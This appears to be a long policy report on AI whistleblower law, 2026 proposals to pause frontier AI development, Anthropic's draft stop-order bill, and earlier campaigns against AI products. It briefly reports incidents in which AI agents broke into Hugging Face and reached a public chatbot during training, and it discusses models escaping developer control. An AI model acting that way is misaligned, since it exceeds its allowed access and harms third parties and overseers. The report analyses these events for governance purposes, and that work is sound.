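California's SB 53, which makes large developers follow their published safety frameworks, also protects some whistleblowers. Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of its AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed US act | EU rules |
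|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Pending in Congress | Cover AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers' employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work |
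| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Federal violations involving AI, failures to address a substantial and specific danger, and some security lapses | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues able to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers | The employer or an authority, and the public in limited cases |
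| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Interim relief and compensation, with details set by each country |

In California, an employee who sues must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where the company cites misconduct and the employees suspect another motive, a court could therefore demand the evidence that the company has declined to publish.

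But SB 53 might not have helped the three researchers. Their jobs probably made them covered employees, but the law does not list outside evaluators among the people they can safely tell, so messages to METR or Redwood would need some other protection. The researchers' internal warnings might be protected under SB 53 if they described a specific enough danger. Coxon's posts were even further from the law's protection, since he addressed the public and described a danger created by the whole industry.

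The EU protects some disclosures to the press and public. A whistleblower can generally go public if an authority fails to act in time, usually three months, or immediately if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. It is uncertain how much these rules would help an employee in San Francisco, because the courts of EU countries enforce them.

### Dangers that break no law

The Right to Warn signatories complained that an act can be dangerous without being illegal. SB 53 partly addresses this complaint by letting covered employees report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no rule. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The danger must involve certain kinds of harm, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping control, and must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a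 single incident.

Suppose an engineer believes that a chatbot is making lonely teenagers dependent on it. The harm builds up slowly, one user at a time, so it would probably not count as a catastrophic risk. Other California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but the engineer would have to identify a law that the company was breaking. An employee who opposed ChatGPT's adult mode, as Ryan Beiermeister did, could face the same problem.

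The requirement of a "specific" danger is also hard to meet in research on catastrophic risk. A researcher may believe that a new training method slightly raises the chance of disaster without being able to describe how the disaster would happen. The proposed federal act sets no minimum number of deaths, but it also requires a substantial and specific danger.

Employers can reasonably object that a looser standard would turn every technical disagreement into a legal dispute. Safety researchers often disagree, and one who loses an argument may be wrong. Legislators could address this objection by protecting only good-faith reports to officials who can keep them confidential. The law would then protect employees from retaliation without letting them force a decision on the company.

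Anthropic's stock market flotation gives its employees another way to raise concerns, because US law protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. If Anthropic told investors that a safeguard worked when its staff knew it did not, an employee could report the false statement even if the weak safeguard broke no AI law.

State protection for whistleblowers could also shrink. According to Wiblin, the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated would have stopped states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans. Employees in California would then probably have had fewer kinds of legal violations to report.

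### Trade secrets and security

Companies have stronger reasons for secrecy about AI than about most products. A description of a model's design could save a rival months of work, and details of an unfixed vulnerability could help an attacker. An employee may also not realize that facts that are harmless on their own can be revealing when combined.

These are good reasons to limit who receives a disclosure, but not to forbid disclosure altogether. US law already lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. That protection does not cover reports of dangerous conduct that breaks no law. It also depends on officials understanding the technical evidence, and the people best able to judge that evidence often work for evaluators such as METR, which the law treats as ordinary outsiders. Legislators could add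 approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients and require them to keep the secrets confidential.

### What happened to 30 earlier whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for lessons in other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case reading interviews, news articles and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the disclosure.

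Employers or others clearly retaliated against 17 of the whistleblowers (57%). The record is unclear for up to three more, who would raise the share to 67%. Between 43% and 57% suffered career harm, and four received death threats. At least 87% had a moral motive, though many had other motives too. Money was one of the motives in 27% of cases, even though rewards were rarely available.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation. By their last report, more than 80% had gone outside it. This suggests that ignoring an internal complaint makes an external one more likely. It also fits the Right to Warn proposal, in which employees would go public only after other channels had failed.

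Beri and Baker acknowledge that they studied only people whose disclosures succeeded. People who stayed silent or whom every official ignored would probably not appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. The study therefore cannot show how often whistleblowing works, or which conditions make it work. Famous cases also tend to involve people who gave their names, which probably explains why only 13% were anonymous. Even without these biases, a sample of 30 leaves a margin of error of about 17 percentage points on the retaliation figure.

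The timing of the cases makes them a poor guide to AI releases. In 80% of them the wrongdoing continued over time, typically for about three years where Beri and Baker could establish the dates. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. That is soon enough to stop a long-running fraud but far too late to stop a model that launches in a month. The findings are probably more relevant to a company that repeatedly breaks its safety framework than to a single disputed launch.

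The organisations were also larger, with a median of about 38,000 employees, roughly seven times as many as Anthropic. An anonymous employee is easier to identify in a smaller company, especially on a small safety team.

Beri and Baker recommend a government office that could protect and advise AI whistleblowers and accept anonymous tips. They also propose paying whistleblowers a share of any resulting penalty, perhaps 10% to 30%, as the SEC does. The SEC's programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, but AI penalties are much smaller. A whistleblower's share of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $100,000 to $300,000, far less than the roughly $1.7 million in equity that Kokotajlo risked to keep his right to criticise OpenAI.

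## Proposals to pause development or release

A pause is a temporary halt to training, internal use or release. People who call for one usually want several companies to stop at the same time, whereas most of the objections covered so far concerned one product or one company's conduct.

### What stops, who stops and what ends the pause

A company that pauses training stops making its next model more capable but can keep selling the models it has. If it pauses internal use, it keeps a finished model away from its own staff, who might otherwise use it to write code or help build its successor. If it pauses only the release, customers wait while the company keeps using the model. Someone who worries about chatbots harming teenagers may be satisfied with a pause in release, but someone who fears that a model will escape human control needs the company to stop earlier.

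One company can stop alone, as OpenAI did in September 2026. Several can agree to stop together, although competitors who agree to limit their output may break antitrust law. A government can also order a halt. Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

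A pause can end on a fixed date, when developers meet a safety condition, or when the company decides it is ready. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for a safety condition in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* He and his co-authors proposed that all leading developers pause whenever testing finds dangerous capabilities in one developer's model, so there could be many pauses over the years. Schuett wanted governments to enforce this eventually. Until then, he suggested, developers could hire the same auditor and write the duty to pause into their contracts with it.

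### Why companies that want a pause may not start one

Suppose that companies A and B each earn 5 points a month when both pause or both continue, before any losses from accidents. If only one continues, it takes 3 points of business from the other. Each company that continues also creates a risk of a serious accident, which would turn customers and regulators against the whole industry. That risk lowers both companies' earnings by 2 points on average. Each cell of the table lists A's points first.

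| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A continues | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Companies A and B each get 5 points if both pause, but only 1 if both continue. Whatever B does, though, A gains one point by continuing. It gets 6 instead of 5 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. B faces the same choice, so both continue. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

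Verification can make keeping a pause agreement more rewarding than breaking it. Suppose companies A and B agree to pause for six months, and B will resume as soon as it catches A cheating. A earns 5 points a month while both pause, 6 while it cheats undetected, and 1 after B resumes. A earns 30 points by keeping its promise. If it cheats from the start and B finds out after one month, it earns only 11. If B takes five months to find out, A earns 31 and does better by cheating. A also earns 31 if it cheats only in the last month, because B has no time left to respond. This is one reason to end a pause when developers meet a safety condition instead of on a known date.

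A legal order changes the result more directly. If a company expects to lose more than 1 point a month in penalties by continuing, it does better to pause, regardless of what its rival does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a fine of 4 points for each month of violation works only if the authorities catch more than a quarter of violations.

These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If a company expects to lose more than 3 points to accidents by continuing, it should stop even if its rival does not. A bad incident can quickly raise that estimate. A company that thinks the risk is close to zero has almost nothing to gain even from a joint pause, and would give up the benefits of a new model.

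OpenAI described a similar problem in November 2026, saying it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the best-known call for a pause on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories.

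The laboratories did not pause. Altman said that April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini model, which it launched in December. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks later that year. The letter may have helped create the political pressure for them, but the British government also created pressure by asking companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

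Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that researchers could not have made good use of the extra months because they could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available at the time. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for technical research, but a weaker one to a pause that gives legislators time to write rules, which the signatories also wanted.

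In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Its supporters ranged from Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

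The statement included no test for whether a company was getting close to building the prohibited system, and no leading developer adopted the statement. Thirteen months later, according to NDTV Profit, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. That is closer to the signatories' position than anything the company said in 2025, but OpenAI did not accept their two conditions.

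### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if it could not meet its own safety requirements for them.

Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

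Even if this argument is sound, the remaining commitment is very weak. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have the lead that would oblige it to stop. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software blog Tech Trenches, makes a similar complaint about a later Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, arguing that at least one rival would always refuse and so Anthropic would never have to slow down.

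Karnofsky (2024) had defended revising such promises before Anthropic changed its own. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* compared safety commitments to an early version of a product, which companies should release quickly and then improve. Karnofsky wanted critics to focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revised their rules and whether they resolved the open questions. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, was right that nobody could have written a good framework at the first attempt. But Anthropic went beyond correcting a faulty test and removed the consequence of failing one.

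The change also weakened Anthropic's internal advocates, who can no longer tell executives that they have already promised to stop.

### Calls from inside the industry

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for slower AI development. When it launched in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed it, including Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed. Most people who signed the 2023 letter worked outside the leading laboratories, so companies could ignore them without upsetting their own staff.

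Amodei took up the phrase in his essay that September and linked to the letter's website. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was helping to build its successors, so progress had become much faster since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. His plan had three parts:

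- Every leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first part. Altman endorsed the call and matched that commitment. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk was therefore describing a pause in release, while Amodei wanted the models to improve more slowly.

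According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. The governments whose help the plan would need did not support it. Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits that none of them would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He would base the limits partly on a model's perplexity score, which measures how poorly it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text on average, so a lower score is better. The scores of OpenAI's models had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 at a recent milestone, according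 to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki expected new and unpredictable abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that he did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Eight days later he and Greg Brockman made their own proposal for common thresholds.

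Davidmanheim (2026) identified a problem with the measure in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, on the day Pachocki published. Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one in four. The model that reads the word as one token scores 1.39, while the model that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one in two, averages 0.69 per token. They predict the word equally well, but the second appears far closer to the limit. Developers could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. They would also need to test on the same text, but OpenAI used its own private code.

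A company could also cheat the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay well short of the limit. They still think the proposal would be good, though less useful than other ways of slowing development.

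### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

| Company | What stopped | Length | Reason given | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Two weeks for some training; until 28 August for the large run | The Hugging Face break-in | Over |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools | No end date set at the start | Safety and security work | Apparently over |
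| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | Protecting the weights and improving alignment | In force; Anthropic may extend it |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to make later models more capable | 14 days per model | An experiment with a waiting period | Announced on 30 November |

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November and was describing the pause in the past tense by the end of that month, so it had probably resumed at least some of the work. It said stopping had a "real competitive cost" but did not quantify it.

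Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The models it already sells are unaffected.

The blog Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a new base model for more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, the blog accepts that the schedule changed, but only Anthropic can judge when the work is good enough to continue.

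The six-week delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and use the better methods when the training run starts. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because rivals are so close, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Both could be right, since a delay can matter to a company's competitive position without much affecting when dangerous AI arrives.

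Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of its lead. This earlier delay in release lasted longer than the six weeks but drew less attention.

### Whether advocates caused the pauses

Security incidents explain OpenAI's pauses better than advocacy does. OpenAI did not pause when two employees warned of weak monitoring, but it did after the attack on Hugging Face.

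The September pause followed further incidents. In one of them, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by InfoCom, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) reported, the day before Amodei's first essay, that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories. About two weeks later, OpenAI paused without waiting for the other laboratories. The new incidents are the most likely reason it went further than Altman had suggested. But employees had been pressing for a slower pace since July, and their support must have made the decision easier to announce.

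The case that advocates had influence is stronger for Anthropic. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay. However, he had urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, so an incident at a rival probably contributed. Anthropic had disclosed the delay by 26 October, so Pachocki's proposal cannot have caused it. The staff letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation both came early enough to have influenced it, and Anthropic had much more reason to listen to its own employees than to a campaign group.

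Anthropic also had commercial reasons to protect its weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without paying to develop it. The delay did not visibly hurt its share price, which rose 15.9% on the day Amodei's essay appeared, according to WPXI. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay.

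The 14-day waiting period most clearly reflects advocates' ideas. Lifland's outside research group, the AI Futures Project, had written about such waits, which it called "deployment lags", before Amodei adopted one. He may have arrived at the idea separately.

### Anthropic's draft stop-order bill

By June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 16 October, Politico revealed the terms of Anthropic's draft federal bill, which set a high threshold for using that power.

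The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* sets out the procedure:

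1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department and possibly paid by the developer, assesses the model.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of the listed kinds, it tells the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The department decides whether to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.
4. The judge decides, and no other federal agency or official may suspend the model.

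The word "imminent" matters most here. An evaluator might find that a model could help someone make a biological weapon but have no evidence that anyone is trying to. The department would then struggle to show that the danger was imminent, even though a pause would do the most good at that point.

The bill would also have overridden state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June, Anthropic had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that any such override should be "surgical".

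An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft, saying it would combine government power to block or deter dangerous deployments with compulsory testing and independent evaluation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it pretty reasonable and more than other leading laboratories had done. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, because it gave officials less power to write rules and to shut down models in an emergency. He thought someone who took safety seriously might accept those limits if they did not trust the president to use the powers responsibly. Anthropic had a reason for such distrust, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June.

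In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz read the same limits as a sign that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. He also objected to the timing, because the bill could have passed in the final weeks of a Republican Congress. Both explanations for the limits are plausible. A judge would protect any company from political revenge, but the strict test would also protect a company that had built something dangerous.

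After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrode state law. Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. In passages that Lifland quotes, he wants the government to be able to use a well-defined process to block commercial releases, internal use and training that present an "unacceptable risk to the public". He no longer requires the danger to be imminent. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he also says that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

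Criticism may not be the only cause of these later changes. Democrats won the House and Senate in November, which made the original draft much harder to pass because they had largely resisted overriding state rules. Amodei's essay is an outline, so critics will still need to see how a revised bill defines "unacceptable".

### The case against a pause

Many opponents of a pause argue that it would let China catch up. Anthropic says in its paper on the US and China in 2028 that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful systems first.

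The strength of this argument depends on how much China's progress relies on American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from the answers American models give and from proven American methods and published ideas. If US companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy for about as long. Limits on computing power or on AI-driven research would shrink the US lead more, but ChinaTalk thinks the US would probably keep some of it.

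That leaves room for a short slowdown but not a very long one. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would require many years of slower development, which no American lead could cover. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing. They disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is, and nobody has good evidence on that.

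A long pause would also delay benefits. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If Amodei is right, a delay of several years would lead to many preventable deaths. A pause in training would lead to fewer than a ban on use, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models.

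Some critics doubt that the danger justifies these proposals. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and his prediction about the internet is a guess about future systems. Karnofsky, who takes the risks seriously, accepts that they are poorly understood and that premature rules could obstruct progress. Others distrust the people giving the warnings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. He agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but does not want the companies to police themselves. Amodei's commercial interests are a good reason to put somebody else in charge of a pause, but they do not show that his warning is wrong.

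A pause is difficult to verify even if everyone agrees to it. Governments struggled to discover how far rivals had got with nuclear weapons, and experts at the research organisation RAND expect AI software to be even harder to track, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025). Inspectors could track chips instead, because a few companies supply most of them. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* describes a proposal for a global register of AI chips, though the proposal's proponents acknowledged that some dangerous specialised models need very little computing power. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check promises made by companies that let them in, but could do little about a secret project in another country.

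A pause in release also doesn't restrict a company's own use of a model, as the Hugging Face attack showed. In his second essay, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's own 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, so for now Anthropic's staff decide which research has to wait.

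## Public campaigns and the record of withdrawn AI systems

Campaign groups, journalists and bereaved families rarely see an AI system before its launch, so most of their successes are withdrawals or restrictions of systems already in use. Because they take no part in the company's decisions, they have to make it damaging for the company to keep the product.

### How outsiders raise the cost of a product

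Campaigners start with evidence they can gather without the company's help. They open test accounts, file freedom of information requests or collect testimony from people the system has harmed. They then take the evidence to the press, because a company can easily ignore a private complaint. Bad publicity matters most when it leads customers to cancel, staff to refuse the work, a court to award damages or a regulator to open an investigation.

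Publicity alone sometimes gets a quick result. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with minors. Meta called the findings "manufactured" but restricted such conversations for minors, according to Duffy (2025), in *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn't use AI companion apps, safety group says*. The newspaper's report almost certainly caused the change.

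A company can also fix the fault that reporters found and leave similar ones alone. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes how journalists revealed in 2016 that Facebook sorted users by "ethnic affinity" and let advertisers exclude some of those groups. Facebook first defended the categories, then three months later removed them from advertisements for housing, credit and jobs. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint alleging that another Facebook tool let employers show job advertisements only to men. Campaigns against this kind of harm are harder to start because victims cannot observe it, and the ACLU had trouble finding people to complain about advertisements they had never seen.

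### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology, and most of its staff learned of the work around the time Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned.

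On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

The protest very probably caused the decision. It came first, and Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Google had earlier expected the work to grow from about $15 million to as much as $250 million a year, according to internal emails obtained by reporters. Nobody suggested that the software had failed or that the customer was unhappy. The staff had started the campaign, and Google needed them more than it needed a small military contract, though press coverage and a supporting letter from academics added to the pressure.

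The protest had much less effect on what the Pentagon did. It changed who built Maven and may have delayed it, but it did not stop its use. Google worked on the contract until it expired, and other companies, including Palantir, continued the programme. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million.

Google removed the pledge from its principles in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead. By then Google's staff had lost some of their bargaining power. In April 2024 the company fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract it shares with Amazon to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Google kept the contract, which was already signed and far larger than Maven. The company had also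 laid off 12,000 people the year before, so threats to resign probably worried it less.

### The Gender Shades audits

In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that labels a face as male or female. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They chose the photographs to include enough women and enough people with dark skin. The software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

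Anyone could have bought access to these products and run the same test. The companies had advertised high overall accuracy, but the researchers reported results for each group separately, so customers could see which groups the errors affected. The researchers also sent their results to the companies before publication, which gave the companies time to prepare a fix.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini asked whether the publicity had made any difference. In August 2018, they ran the same photographs through new versions of the three products. They also added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

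| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies had improved, most of all for darker-skinned women, the group with the worst results. Error rates for this group fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's 2018 error rate for the same group was close to those of IBM and Face++ a year earlier.

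Comparing several companies gives better evidence of influence than one company's improvement would. If Microsoft alone had improved, the cause could have been ordinary technical progress. But Amazon and Kairos worked in the same industry, could read the same research and had the same time to improve, and they still made far more errors than Microsoft and Face++. General progress is therefore unlikely to explain all of the difference.

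The comparison has weaknesses. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, so they could not measure how much either had changed. The study covered only five companies, and they were not assigned to the two groups at random. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, and may have improved more on that test than in ordinary use. The companies had received both private warnings and public criticism, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

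Amazon objected that labelling a face as male or female is a different task from matching it to a named person, which is what police do. That is correct, and a low error rate on one does not guarantee a low error rate on the other. Dozens of AI researchers nonetheless defended the audit in an open letter and asked Amazon to stop selling the technology to police.

Improving a product is also different from withdrawing it. Better accuracy helps people who mainly worry that police will arrest the wrong person. But people who object to police tracking protesters may be worse off, because more accurate software tracks protesters better and the company can say it has dealt with the criticism. Better accuracy would weaken Axon's promise about its body cameras too, because the promise was based partly on the software being unreliable.

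### Amazon's moratorium on police use

The campaign against Amazon's face recognition software, Rekognition, began in earnest in May 2018, when the ACLU published documents about its use by police in Oregon and Florida. In July the group used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, and that police should use 99%.

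Amazon's employees, civil rights groups and some shareholders asked the company to stop selling its facial recognition software to police. At the annual meeting in May 2019, a proposal to restrict sales won only about 2% of the vote, and Amazon kept selling it to police for another year.

On 10 June 2020 Amazon announced that it would stop police from using Rekognition, its face recognition software, for one year. A Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd 16 days earlier, and protests against racist policing had spread across the country. Two days before Amazon's announcement, IBM had said it was leaving the general face recognition business. Democrats in Congress had just introduced a police reform bill that would limit the technology. The day after Amazon's announcement, Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to US police until there was a federal law regulating it.

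The protests and IBM's announcement best explain why Amazon acted that week, since two years of campaigning had not persuaded it to. The protesters were mostly not asking Amazon for anything, but the audits and the ACLU's work had already made police face recognition a well-known example of racial bias, so a company that wanted to respond had an obvious product to suspend. Without that work, Amazon might have only made a donation and a statement. The company did not mention bias or the audits, and said only that it hoped Congress would use the year to pass suitable rules.

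Amazon probably gave up little money, because few police forces were known to be customers. One of them, Orlando's, had already ended its trial in July 2019. The city said it lacked the resources to make progress, and its police had struggled with the equipment. Civil rights groups had opposed the trial throughout, but it might well have ended without their opposition.

In May 2021 Amazon indefinitely extended its moratorium on police use of its face recognition software. The protests had faded by then, which makes the extension some evidence of a lasting change. Police could still buy face recognition from other companies, such as Clearview AI, so the moratorium restricted Amazon's sales more than police use of the technology.

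### Character.AI and minors

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, including romantic ones. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, whose last conversation was with one of its chatbots. Two more families sued that December. The company added safety measures but continued to let teenagers use its chatbots.

In April 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for parents, worked with Stanford University researchers to test Character.AI and two similar services. It found that the services easily produced sexual content and dangerous advice, and recommended that nobody under 18 use them. Duffy reported that Character.AI had refused to complete the group's disclosure form, saying the form asked for a large amount of proprietary information. The testers did not need the form because they could use the app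 like any other customer.

In May a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In September more families sued, parents testified in the Senate, and the Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected children. On 28 October two senators introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. The next day Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November.

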